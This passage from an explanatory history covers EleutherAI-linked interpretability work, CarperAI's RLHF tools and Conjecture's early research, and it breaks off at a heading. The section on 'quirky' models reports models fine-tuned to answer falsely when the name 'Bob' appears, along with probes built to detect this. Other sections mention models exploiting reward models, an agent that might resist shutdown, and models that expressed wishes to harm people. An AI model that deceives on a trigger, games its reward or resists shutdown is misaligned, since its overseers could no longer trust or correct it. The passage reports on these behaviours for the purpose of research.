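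A poor description can still score well. One feature scored 97 percent on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. Its description correctly mentioned web addresses, but not which part of an address activated the feature. The inactive excerpts can also be too easy to rule out. If a feature responds to "bank" only in articles about finance, the description "the word bank" may score well because few random excerpts contain the word. Paulo and colleagues suggested testing descriptions on text that activates similar features, and noted that many existing descriptions would fail this test.

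Some features are easier to describe by what they make a model write than by the text that activates them. One feature in Gemma made the model produce words about reputation, but the text that activated it had no simple pattern. For such features, Paulo and colleagues strengthened the feature, let the model write a few tokens, and measured whether that text made the description more likely. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test.

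Later work has tried to make the descriptions more precise. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) argues that descriptions in ordinary language can be vague and inconsistent. It replaces them with a structured notation, which was equally accurate but shorter and more consistent. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) uses an AI agent that proposes several explanations and writes prompts to test them. The agent's explanations were better than those from a single attempt. Adding tests is sensible because a model that labels a feature from a fixed set of excerpts cannot check its guess.

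### Quirky models

EleutherAI has also studied whether researchers can read the truth from a model's activations when its answers are false. The Alignment Research Center, a safety organization, named this problem "eliciting latent knowledge" in 2021. To study it, researchers need models that give a wrong answer but represent the right one internally.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues made 96 "quirky" models by fine-tuning eight models, including six Pythia models, on 12 sets of questions. Each quirky model learned to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a particular mistake if it contained "Bob". In the addition questions, for example, a model given "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

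The researchers then trained probes, small linear classifiers that use a model's activations to predict whether an answer is right. They trained the probes only on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. The best method recovered 75 percent of the gap in performance between a probe trained on Bob's answers and one trained on Alice's. Probes on middle layers worked best, because those on later layers sometimes predicted the model's upcoming output instead of the truth. A separate detector, also trained only on Alice's easy questions, distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average score of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

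These results are encouraging, but the test is easier than the real problem. The models had already learned a lot before they were trained on Bob's mistakes, and fine-tuning kept rewarding them for answering Alice correctly, so training favored keeping track of the truth. A model that had learned to deceive people in some other way might store its knowledge differently. The best probe recovered 76 percent of the gap after fine-tuning that changed few parameters, and 69 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. Methods that needed no correct answers did worse, and training them on more questions made them worse still.

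Researchers elsewhere have used the quirky models to test new methods. *MechELK* (2026) includes them in its experiments alongside TruthfulQA. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites the result as background for a different approach, in which a model learns a second persona that reports on what the model knows.

### The tools in 2025 and 2026

EleutherAI's newer papers mostly apply and test these methods. By early 2026, it listed papers on detecting anomalies in quirky models, using sparse autoencoders to change when a model refuses requests, and judging autoencoders without written descriptions. Biderman also co-wrote a survey of the field's unsolved problems with researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025).

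The institute's emphasis has also shifted. An older web page, EleutherAI's *Interpretability*, listed eliciting latent knowledge as its current project. As of late 2026, EleutherAI calls its interpretability work "Interpretability Over Time", a name that reflects the research on training it began with Pythia.

Anyone can install six EleutherAI packages from PyPI, the main directory of Python packages. Three cover the work on LEACE, Delphi and latent knowledge. The other three train sparse autoencoders, trace a model's behavior to its training data, and count token sequences in large collections of text.

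Paulo and colleagues also published their feature descriptions for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B with Neuronpedia, an open platform where people can examine and alter models' internals. The platform now has newer tools too, including Gurnee and colleagues' Jacobian lens. According to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, the platform added an improved version of that lens in October 2026, and in November it added another lens and 8.6 million neurons from nine models.

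## What did CarperAI reproduce of human-feedback training?

CarperAI was a lab that grew out of EleutherAI in 2022. It built open tools for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method OpenAI had used to make GPT-3 follow instructions. It reproduced OpenAI's work on summarizing Reddit posts and the helpfulness part of Anthropic's work on dialogue, using models of up to 20 billion parameters and preference data that OpenAI and Anthropic had collected. CarperAI and its partners promised a large open model trained on new feedback, but the chatbot they released was much smaller and depended on Meta's LLaMA.

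### How RLHF works

A pretrained model may respond to a question with more questions, because many web pages go on that way. RLHF trains the model on people's judgments of its answers. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used it at OpenAI to improve summaries. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, then used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, in three stages:

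1. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model trains on them by predicting the next token. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this stage and hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers.
2. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and people rank them. A second network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers people prefer. OpenAI used 33,000 prompts here.
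3. The model answers more prompts, 31,000 in this case, and the reward model scores the answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model learns from pairs of answers. If x is the prompt, y₁ the answer a person preferred and y₂ the other one, its loss is

loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here r is the reward model's score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between two scores into a probability that a person prefers y₁.

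Suppose someone on Reddit asks for tips before a first date at the beach. One summary of the post mentions that it is a first date, the other doesn't, and a labeler prefers the one that does. If the reward model scores that summary 1.5 and the other 0.5, the difference is 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Training lowers the loss by raising the preferred summary's score relative to the other's.

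In the last stage, the model tries to maximize the score minus a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives to answer y, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the model from stage 1 gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Let β be 0.1. If the model has become 20 times as likely to write the preferred summary, the penalty is 0.1 × log 20, or 0.30, and R is 1.20. Now suppose a strange summary scores 1.8, but the model has become 10,000 times as likely to write it. The penalty is 0.92 and R is only 0.88, so the strange summary is worth less despite its higher score.

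Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It encourages the model to keep trying different answers, and it prevents the answers from differing too much from those the reward model was trained on. If they differ too much, the model can find answers that score well but that people dislike, a problem that EleutherAI co-founder Leo Gao later studied at OpenAI.

Both OpenAI teams used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much the model changes in one update. PPO needs a lot of memory, because the program has to load three or four models at once. It is also slow, because the model must keep generating new answers during training. Still, labelers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained with PPO, to those from the original GPT-3, which is over 100 times as large.

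### Was CarperAI part of EleutherAI?

Louis Castricato was a doctoral student at Brown University and a member of EleutherAI. In an early 2024 interview, Interconnects' *Interviewing Louis Castricato of Synth Labs and Eleuther AI on RLHF*, he recalled trying PPO on language models in 2021 and finding the existing library, Leandro von Werra's TRL, buggy and unmaintained. Castricato and Alex Havrilla copied its code, planning only to make it run on many GPUs and contribute the change back. They ended up rewriting it on EleutherAI's computing cluster and founded CarperAI to develop the result, trlX.

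Early descriptions of CarperAI's status conflict. In October 2022, CarperAI described itself as the newest lab within its parent organization, EleutherAI, and Phang and colleagues described it the same way. But Habib's *Humanloop partners with Stability AI to build the first open-source InstructGPT*, which announced the same project, called CarperAI a subsidiary of Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. A few months later, EleutherAI listed CarperAI among three groups that had left to start their own organizations.

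Castricato's account explains most of this. CarperAI began inside EleutherAI and "joined stability" shortly afterwards, so the descriptions probably date from when it was moving between the two. Stability AI was also supporting EleutherAI at the time, which would have added to the confusion. It is unclear whether CarperAI was ever a separate legal company, but Stability AI had clearly become its main backer. Of the five authors who listed CarperAI as an affiliation on the trlX paper, three also listed Stability AI. Three other authors listed EleutherAI, so the groups kept working together after the split.

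### What the software did

A trlX user supplies a model and either a reward function or a set of texts with rewards attached. The reward function can be any code. One example in CarperAI's instructions for the project, *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X*, counts how often the word "cats" appears, so training with it would teach GPT-2 to write "cats" as often as possible. For RLHF, the reward function is a trained reward model.

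*trlX* (Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues, 2023) describes several ways to save memory. PPO normally keeps a full second copy of the model to calculate the penalty. trlX can freeze the lower layers and share them between the two copies. On a simple sentiment task, the team could freeze about half the layers without reducing the highest reward the model reached. Another technique, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, LoRA trained only 0.03 percent as many numbers and cut memory use to about a third. With both techniques, a medium-sized model could fit on one consumer graphics card.

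The library also offered an alternative to PPO called implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), which learns from a fixed set of answers, so the model doesn't have to generate new ones during training. Havrilla and colleagues assigned a reward of +1 to each answer people had preferred and −1 to each one they had rejected. ILQL trains an extra part of the network to estimate the reward each possible next token will lead to, then uses the estimates to adjust the model's choices. To the team's surprise, the +1 and −1 labels worked better than scores from a reward model, probably because the reward model sometimes scored a rejected answer above the preferred one.

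### Two published results, partly reproduced

To test trlX, the team repeated two well-known experiments and asked people to compare the trained models' answers with those of same-sized models given only supervised training.

| | Summarization | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Original work | OpenAI, 2020 | Anthropic, 2022 |
| Model sizes | 440 million to 20 billion parameters | 160 million to 20 billion parameters |
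| Preference data | OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries | Helpfulness comparisons from Anthropic |
| Wins for PPO | Over 70% at the two largest sizes | At least 60% at every size |
| Wins for ILQL | Slightly fewer than PPO | At least 60% |

Havrilla and colleagues say their win rates are comparable to those in the original papers, which is misleading for summarization. OpenAI compared its models' summaries with ones written by people, and its 6.7-billion-parameter model won about 65 percent of the time after a correction for length. CarperAI compared its models with their own supervised versions, which are probably easier to beat, since a supervised model with about 13 billion parameters won 43 percent of comparisons with the human summaries in OpenAI's tests. CarperAI showed that reinforcement learning improved its models, but not that they were as good as OpenAI's.

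In the dialogue experiment, CarperAI trained only on the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data, which also covers harmlessness. If a user asked for something harmful, annotators were instructed to ignore the harm when choosing the more helpful answer. Although they rated harmfulness separately, the experiment is weak evidence that RLHF with open tools makes models safer.

OpenAI had noticed that InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, a side effect of RLHF that researchers call the alignment tax. CarperAI found something new about this effect when it tried skipping the supervised stage. The table shows average accuracy on six tests, calculated from the paper's results.

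| Training | 6.9 billion parameters | 20 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 41% | 48% |
| Supervised only | 33% | 38% |
| Supervised, then PPO | 34% | 38% |
| PPO only | 42% | 47% |
| ILQL | 40% | 48% |

Almost all of the loss came from the supervised stage. Much of it was on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, where the 20-billion-parameter model's score fell from 26 to 4 percent. Some of that drop may reflect a change in how the model words its answers rather than lost knowledge. Skipping the supervised stage worked only for the two larger models, since the smaller ones couldn't learn to earn a high reward without it.

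CarperAI could not show whether larger models gain more from RLHF, because it compared each model's summaries with a different baseline. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) compared every model's summaries with the same human-written ones. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, four times each, and the larger models' summaries were preferred more often. The two larger sizes also outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. Although GPT-3.5 judged the summaries instead of people, their study is a more convincing reproduction of OpenAI's summarization work than CarperAI's.

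Huang and colleagues also listed more than 20 details that someone repeating the work would need to get right. For example, programmers often pad the texts in a batch to the same length with the token that marks the end of a text. The training code ignores padding, so it also ignores the tokens that mark real endings, and the model never learns when to stop writing.

### Borrowed preferences and limited scale

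In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls preference data the "engine" of the method. CarperAI had to use preference data from the companies it wanted to catch up with. Its best reward model for dialogue agreed with people's choices 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Accuracy rose by about 1.8 percentage points for every 10,000 additional comparisons, so more data would probably have helped.

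Havrilla and colleagues looked for a cheaper source of preference labels. They asked text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's instruction-following models, to choose between pairs of answers, and it agreed with people at most 64 percent of the time. GPT-NeoX-20B agreed 57 percent of the time. They also trained a reward model on the assumption that a larger model's answer is always better than a smaller one's. It picked the larger model's answer over 90 percent of the time, but matched human preferences only 61 percent of the time.

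The experiments were also much smaller than OpenAI's. The developers of trlX said it could train models with 70 billion parameters or more, but for models above 20 billion the paper reports training speeds and no measure of quality. Castricato told Interconnects that PPO at 70 billion parameters typically took about 100 GPUs. trlX used separate software to write answers and to update the weights, so it had to copy the new weights across after each update. The team never found an efficient way to do this.

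PPO was also unreliable. Models learned to exploit the reward model if training went on too long or the penalty was too weak. Castricato advised starting hundreds of runs, stopping almost all of them after a few steps and keeping the few that looked promising. A company could afford that much more easily than a volunteer or a university group. CarperAI let outsiders experiment with RLHF, but they still could not repeat InstructGPT itself, at GPT-3's full size and with prompts from real customers.

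### The model CarperAI promised

In October 2022, CarperAI announced a partnership to release an open model trained to follow instructions. EleutherAI and the AI startup Multi would train it, Scale AI and Humanloop would help collect human feedback, and Hugging Face would host the model. Habib, Humanloop's chief executive, said it would have 70 billion parameters.

Six months later, on April 28, 2023, Stability AI released StableVicuna, which CarperAI's Duy Phung had trained with trlX.

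| | Plan, October 2022 | StableVicuna, April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 13 billion |
| Starting point | A new model, trained from scratch | Vicuna, based on Meta's LLaMA |
| Preference data | Newly collected | From OpenAssistant, Anthropic and Stanford |
| Access | Open to everyone | Required Meta's permission to use LLaMA |

For the supervised stage, the developers combined human-written conversations from the volunteer project OpenAssistant with about 490,000 examples written by OpenAI's models. The preference data contained about 517,000 examples, two thirds of them from Stanford. None of the data was feedback that CarperAI or its partners had collected for this model.

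StableVicuna was only partly open, though Stability AI called it the first large-scale open-source chatbot trained with RLHF. Stability AI published only the differences between StableVicuna's weights and LLaMA's, so users had to apply to Meta for the LLaMA weights. Commercial use was not allowed, according to The Decoder's *Stability AI's new open-source chatbot uses ChatGPT's special sauce*. The European Open Source AI Index notes that Meta had not disclosed LLaMA's training data. The model showed that trlX could produce a working chatbot, but outsiders could not examine its full training history as they could Pythia's.

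Nobody involved seems to have explained publicly why the plan changed. One reason was probably the difficulty of running PPO on very large models. Another may have been that LLaMA, which came out in February 2023, gave developers a strong model they didn't have to train themselves. CarperAI was also busy, because interest in trlX grew rapidly after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Castricato had designed trlX for companies with a thousand GPUs and their own engineers, but many of the new users were bloggers who wanted help with a 400-million-parameter model.

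### What replaced trlX

Castricato left CarperAI in summer 2023 and returned to EleutherAI. CarperAI seems to have faded after that, with no clear end date. In mid-2026, trlX's instructions still listed only PPO and ILQL, although most people training open models had long ago moved to a simpler method.

That method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which other researchers introduced in 2023. It needs no separate reward model. Instead, it takes the pairwise loss for the reward model and replaces the score r(x, y) with

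β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

The language model then trains directly on pairs of answers, using the change in the probability it assigns to each answer as the score. It doesn't write new answers during training, so the process takes little more computation than ordinary fine-tuning. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes DPO as a standard alternative to RLHF for open-weight models. Castricato thought ILQL could have taken DPO's place if ILQL had come out a week after ChatGPT, though he conceded that DPO was simpler.

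By early 2024, Castricato was starting SynthLabs, a company working on synthetic data for alignment. SynthLabs later worked with EleutherAI to add DPO and reward-model training to GPT-NeoX, the software EleutherAI uses to train its models. The two groups reported that GPT-NeoX ran 30 to 40 percent faster than TRL on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. To check the code, they repeated the training of Zephyr, an open chat model. Their version averaged 63.5 percent on six tests, compared with 62.5 percent for the original.

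Castricato has since stopped working on language models. He quit his doctorate and in 2025 started Overworld, which uses an AI model to generate video game worlds as the player moves through them. He felt that fundamental research on language models was over and only applications were left, according to Fortune's *‘Godmother of AI’ and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (2026). In January 2026, Overworld released an early version of its model that runs on the user's device (Overworld, 2026).

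TRL, the library that Castricato and Havrilla had copied because it was abandoned, stayed popular longer than trlX. It gained support for larger training runs and for DPO. Developers can use newer open systems such as OpenRLHF, HybridFlow and AReaL for bigger jobs. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) cites trlX alongside OpenRLHF and several more recent systems.

Much of the newer software trains models to reason, often on problems where a program can check the answer and no human feedback is needed. But it has the same bottleneck as trlX, where writing answers could take up to ten times as long as the training calculations that followed. AReaL and similar systems reduce the waiting by letting the model write new answers while training continues on earlier ones.

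## Why was Conjecture founded, and what did it first study?

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in London in March 2022 to do alignment research with paid staff and investors' money. In its first eight months, the company looked for better ways to describe what language models are and what happens inside them. It soon admitted that its work on model internals had little practical use. Its essay "Simulators", which compares a language model to a simulation full of characters, has had more lasting influence, and researchers at Anthropic were still developing a version of the idea in 2026.

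### A company instead of a volunteer group

Leahy had worked a day job for most of EleutherAI's existence. In a farewell message that EleutherAI published, Leahy wrote that AI was advancing rapidly, that alignment was far from solved, and that EleutherAI had provided "the skills and friendships necessary" for the next step.

Conjecture announced its founding on April 8, 2022 (Conjecture, 2022). Its investors included Andrej Karpathy, Sam Bankman-Fried, Arthur Breitman, Daniel Gross, the brothers John and Patrick Collison, and Nat Friedman, who had also donated to EleutherAI. The founders thought a for-profit company with products could raise money quickly and would have more investors to choose from, so they could pick ones who supported their aims. They also wanted to offer researchers enough security to develop an idea over several years. They had not decided whether to sell access to models,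 interpretability tools or something else.

Investors can push a company toward profit at the expense of its mission, so the founders kept a supermajority of the voting shares and full control of the board, on which Leahy held the only seat. They told investors that they hoped never to give up either, even if the company went public. Conjecture still needed investors' money.

### What came from EleutherAI?

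Conjecture started with three founders and five employees. It described this team as mostly EleutherAI alumni and formerly independent researchers. Leahy and Black came from EleutherAI, while Adam Shimi, who managed the program for outside researchers, had been an independent researcher. In its account of the departures, EleutherAI names only Leahy and Black as founders who left for Conjecture and does not mention Alfour.

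In their research plans, the founders credited EleutherAI only with giving them hands-on experience of training and studying large models. They also generally accepted the scaling hypothesis, the view that models become much more capable as developers make them larger and train them on more data. They expected methods like those already in use to produce the first artificial general intelligence soon. Nearly two years of building larger and larger models at EleutherAI probably strengthened these beliefs, though the founders didn't say they had learned them there.

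The investors, the products and the salaried theorists were new. So was the rule that work stayed private until an internal review approved its release. Conjecture said it would train advanced models without trying to outdo the most capable ones, and it planned three lines of research:

1. New ways of thinking about large language models.
2. Interpretability methods that would still work on models with many billions of parameters.
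3. The history and philosophy of alignment research, including ideas that people had abandoned too soon.

The third line of research produced essays on method, such as Shimi's "Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment", listed on LessWrong's *Conjecture (org)* page. The first two produced the work that other researchers discussed most.

### The polytope lens

To explain a neural network, researchers have to decide which parts to describe. Single neurons are hard to describe because many respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, responds to both dog noses and metal poles. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping directions. Each direction is a pattern of activity across many neurons.

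Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) argued in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* that directions are not enough either, because the same direction can mean different things at different strengths. When they strengthened the hidden-layer activation produced by a photograph of a cougar, without changing its direction, the classifier labeled the cougar a cheetah.

This can happen because of the activation function, an operation each neuron applies to its result. A common one, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so a neuron is either on or off. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the whole network performs a single linear calculation, which multiplies the inputs by fixed numbers and adds a constant. The inputs for which this holds form a flat-sided region called a polytope, and each polytope has its own linear calculation.

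A network with two inputs, x and y, and two neurons is enough to show this:

a = max(0, x − 1)
b = max(0, y − 2)
output = a − 3b

Let a positive output mean "cat" and a negative one "dog". The two neurons divide the possible inputs into four regions.

| Neuron a | Neuron b | Code | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 00 | 0 |
| on | off | 10 | x − 1 |
| off | on | 01 | 6 − 3y |
| on | on | 11 | x − 3y + 5 |

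The inputs (0.5, 0.5), (1.5, 1.5) and (3, 3) lie in the same direction and differ only in strength. Their outputs are 0 (no answer), 0.5 ("cat") and −1 ("dog"). Direction alone cannot explain the difference. The codes 00, 10 and 11 show that the network used a different formula for each input.

The number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so nobody could list them all for a real network. But two neighboring polytopes differ by only one neuron and usually perform similar calculations. Black and colleagues therefore suggested treating a group of nearby polytopes as the basic unit of meaning. They made three predictions and tested them on InceptionV1 and small versions of GPT-2.

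They first predicted that small regions would each have one meaning. When they sorted activations into clusters, most clusters had a single meaning, such as strings of DNA or a particular emotional state. The result held when they used only the on-off codes. This is weak evidence for polytopes, though, because any small enough region will tend to contain similar things. The team also used a standard method to find directions in GPT-2, and most of those directions had a single meaning too.

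The second prediction was that a network would place more boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class. After adjusting for distance, the team found a small but statistically clear difference. It was larger in later layers and absent in an untrained network.

The third prediction was that a classifier would change its answer when a strengthened or weakened activation crossed a dense band of boundaries. The team found such a band when they weakened activations, but when they strengthened them, the answer often changed where there were few boundaries. They wrote that they were "not sure" whether the new view was worth its extra complexity.

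A commenter on *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* objected that every ReLU network has polytopes, even one with random weights, so the question is whether polytopes help explain what a network has learned. The commenter thought that activation functions turn one set of meaningful directions into another, and that researchers should work out how. Sharkey replied that a network can have both meaningful directions and meaningful polytopes, but acknowledged that clustering does not break an activation into parts, so a region's single meaning may combine simpler ones. This seems the most serious weakness, because a researcher would want to find "cat" and "sofa" separately, without needing another region for every object a cat can sit on. Sparse autoencoders, which Conjecture reported on that December, do separate activations into parts.

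### Reading a model's weights

Later in 2022, Beren Millidge and Black tried to learn what a language model's weights do without running any text through it. They used singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way to write a matrix as a sum of simpler pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how much of an input pattern v is present, multiplies that amount by a number σ, and writes that much of an output pattern u. If an activation contains 2 units of v₁ and σ₁ is 3, the first piece writes 6 units of u₁. The input patterns are all at right angles to one another, as are the output patterns, and the pieces are ordered from largest σ to smallest.

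The method has four steps:

1. Take a weight matrix from one of the model's layers and decompose it.
2. Pick whichever set of patterns, u or v, has the same length as the activations that pass between layers.
3. Multiply each pattern by the matrix that the model uses to score tokens at its output. The logit lens does the same with activations.
4. List the highest-scoring tokens and see whether they have anything in common.

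The words in each list often shared a theme. In one attention head of GPT-2 Medium, separate lists contained words about writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. In another head, a pattern about fire gave words about ice when Millidge and Black reversed its sign. Random matrices produced no such themes.

The two researchers labeled 960 patterns by hand, which took about six hours. They accepted a pattern only if roughly 70 to 80 percent of its top tokens fit one theme. Patterns in the later layers passed most often, and most of those in the first few layers failed. They then had GPT-3 label patterns in three sizes of GPT-2 and used a second prompt to check each label. About 70 to 80 percent passed.

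Conjecture had listed automatic labeling among its ideas in April, and this experiment came before OpenAI used GPT-4 to label neurons in 2023. But GPT-3 tended to invent themes for meaningless lists. Millidge and Black had also found, when labeling by hand, that patterns with smaller values of σ made less sense, while GPT-3 rated patterns about equally meaningful regardless of σ. The automatic figure is therefore probably too high.

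They could also edit a model by subtracting one piece from a weight matrix. Removing the "fire" piece made GPT-2 less likely to write "fire" where a prompt called for it, and removing the "ice" piece made it more likely to write "fire". A single edit rarely changed the model's overall behavior, because many layers do similar work.

Readers raised several objections:

- If two values of σ are nearly equal, their patterns are not well defined, and a small change in the weights can mix them. Millidge and Black replied that the values they had examined were far enough apart. The documentation for TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.SVDInterpreter*, a tool that applies the method, still warns that results can differ between devices.
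- An older technique decomposes a plain table of which words occur in which documents, and it also produces themed lists. A theme may therefore reflect words that often occur together, and not any processing specific to the model.
- SVD can't find more patterns than the matrix has dimensions, whereas superposition implies that there are more. Millidge and Black agreed, and said they were already working on a method without this limit.

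Another reader asked how the result fit with the polytope lens, since this method assumes a direction has the same meaning at any strength. The researchers answered that they were not committed to either view. That was reasonable for a new group, but within months of proposing polytopes, Conjecture had published fairly strong evidence that directions work well for language models.

Researchers still use the decomposition. *Beyond Components*, a 2025 conference paper, uses it to separate independent calculations within one attention head. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, from 2026, offers it as a training-free alternative to sparse autoencoders. *Small Singular Values Matter* found that the pieces with the smallest σ, which Millidge and Black had not examined, also contain learned information. SVD is a common tool, so these papers may not have been influenced by Conjecture's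 work.

### Simulators

Alignment researchers had mostly written about AI systems as agents, which choose actions to reach a goal. In *Simulators*, published in September 2022, a Conjecture researcher who writes as janus argued that this was the wrong way to think about GPT. Janus used "GPT" to mean any GPT-type model trained only to predict the next token. Such a model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens. To generate text, a program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

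janus compared the model to the laws of physics. The laws govern everything that people do, but they are not a person and have no goals. In the same way, the model is a simulator, and the characters in its text are simulacra. If a student fails an exam, nobody concludes that the laws of physics are bad at mathematics. If a character in GPT's text gives a wrong answer, a different prompt may produce a character who gets it right.

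This explained some of GPT's unusual behavior. GPT can continue a speech by a character with any goal or its opposite, and can write several characters who work against each other. It also gives false answers when the person it is imitating would probably be wrong. janus thought researchers underestimated GPT-3 when they tested it with lists of questions, because they measured only the character their prompt happened to produce.

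janus also had an argument from training. An agent that cared about prediction might try to make future text more predictable, or resist being switched off. But during pretraining, a model's predictions never become part of the text it reads next. The training algorithm compares each prediction with the real next token and ignores any later consequences, so it has no reason to favor a model that plans for them. janus called the general claim the prediction orthogonality thesis: a predictor can simulate agents with any goal, at any level of skill up to its own limit.

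Such a model could still be unsafe, since a character it simulates can plan and persuade. The argument also depends on training producing a model that only predicts, which janus listed as an open question.

The essay's connection to EleutherAI is fairly loose. Conjecture had promised the essay in April, and janus thanked eight people for comments, including EleutherAI co-founder Leo Gao. janus also shared the complaint about tests with nostalgebraist, the blogger who invented the logit lens. But janus traced the idea to many hours of writing with GPT-3, and the essay includes some of the text GPT-3 produced. The idea seems to have come from heavy GPT-3 users, some of them close to EleutherAI, rather than from an EleutherAI project.

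One critic thought the essay's central claim was wrong and had led many people to confident mistakes. According to the critic, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* explains the main problem, although Eliezer Yudkowsky probably did not write it as a reply to janus. Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about alignment, pointed out that the internet probably contains a list of numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to give it. Whoever wrote the list only had to multiply primes, but a model that predicts it from left to right has to find the primes from their product, which is much harder. A very good predictor may therefore need abilities that the writers it predicts never had, and it need not work the way they do.

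Davis, another reader, agreed with the critic that models are predictors and thought "simulators" may have been a poor word, but defended the distinction between a model and its characters. The dispute is partly about what the model is supposed to simulate. Some defenders meant only that the text develops step by step according to the model's rule, not that the network contains a copy of the world and runs it forward. On that reading, the essay is right about models that have had only pretraining, but its claim is less surprising. janus later said the essay mostly made obvious points.

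One of its examples was wrong. To show that a predictor can outperform everyone in its training data, janus cited the Decision Transformer, a model said to have achieved top results after learning from random actions. A reader who had tested the model reported that with random data it reached only 4 percent of the performance it achieved with expert data.

The vocabulary spread anyway. The blogger Scott Alexander explained it to a wider audience in *Janus Simulators*, and *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* matched its terms with those of predictive processing, a theory of the brain. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), an academic paper, also used it and cautioned that if a chatbot can send emails, it matters much less whether it has a goal or is only playing a character who does.

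janus had concentrated on pretraining, but developers train chatbots further to act as helpful assistants. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the idea to this later stage. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that further training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. As evidence, they cite models that learned to write insecure code and then expressed a wish to harm people. When the training prompts asked for insecure code, this did not happen. A character who secretly writes unsafe code is probably malicious, while one who does so on request is only following instructions.

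Marks and colleagues claim no originality and name janus as one of several earlier sources, so Conjecture deserves only part of the credit. They don't know whether a model might have goals of its own behind the Assistant. But they could draw on experiments, whereas janus had relied mainly on argument and experience with GPT-3.

### Refine

Conjecture also wanted more people to work on the theory of alignment. Its incubator, Refine, asked new researchers to develop their own research agendas, whereas newcomers to EleutherAI usually started with a small job on someone else's project.

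Five people took part in Refine in 2022 and posted their progress on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. Most said the main benefit was getting to know the field and understanding its hardest problems better. The organizers had hoped for radically different research agendas but did not get them, and they decided not to run Refine again in the foreseeable future. One group of five is too small to show that incubators can't work, but it may have been too much to expect newcomers to propose radically new directions within a few months.

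### The company's own verdict

In November 2022, Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022), in *Conjecture*, a retrospective on the first eight months, wrote that most of their efforts had "not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem". They assessed each part of the work:

| Work | What they concluded |
|---|---|
| Polytope lens | A new perspective with negligible practical use so far |
| "Simulators" | Popular, but experienced researchers did not find it helpful |
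| History and philosophy | Described the hard problem without making it easier |
| Refine | Better at introducing people to the field than at producing research |
| Software for running and studying models | Impressive, but only a means to an end |

Leahy and colleagues thought they had spent too long polishing the polytope paper and "Simulators", partly to attract funding. Senior staff had put a lot of time into approaching the usual funders of alignment research, and for a few months the company had shaped its research to be easy for those funders to understand. They wished they had built products sooner and focused more on venture capital.

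Their standard was very high, since few groups solve any part of a hard problem in eight months. The verdict on polytopes still seems right, but the one on "Simulators" now looks too harsh, because the essay gave people a distinction they kept using.

Conjecture decided to concentrate on fewer projects, work in shorter cycles and publish unfinished results more often. It had also begun developing products under a separate brand, Lemma Labs. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, strongly agreed about publishing sooner, because the field was full of small results that nobody had written up. Alex Flint, another reader, was less sure about shorter cycles, since people who had made real progress on alignment seemed to have done it by thinking about the problem for a long time. Ben Pace had expected less of Conjecture and was pleasantly surprised, but worried that selling products could be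 "the beginning of the end". Pace thought the company might need three to five years of concentrated effort to become clearly profitable and could lose its focus on alignment in the meantime.

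## Why did Conjecture keep work private, change direction and close?

Conjecture kept its work private by default because its founders expected alignment research to produce ideas that would also make AI more powerful. In late 2022 the company moved from interpretability to Cognitive Emulation, a plan to build AI systems from limited parts whose reasoning people could follow. It published so little about the plan that outsiders could hardly judge it. Conjecture shifted toward products in 2025 because it was short of money and faced strong competition, and in March 2026 Leahy announced that the company was closing.

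### Why private by default?

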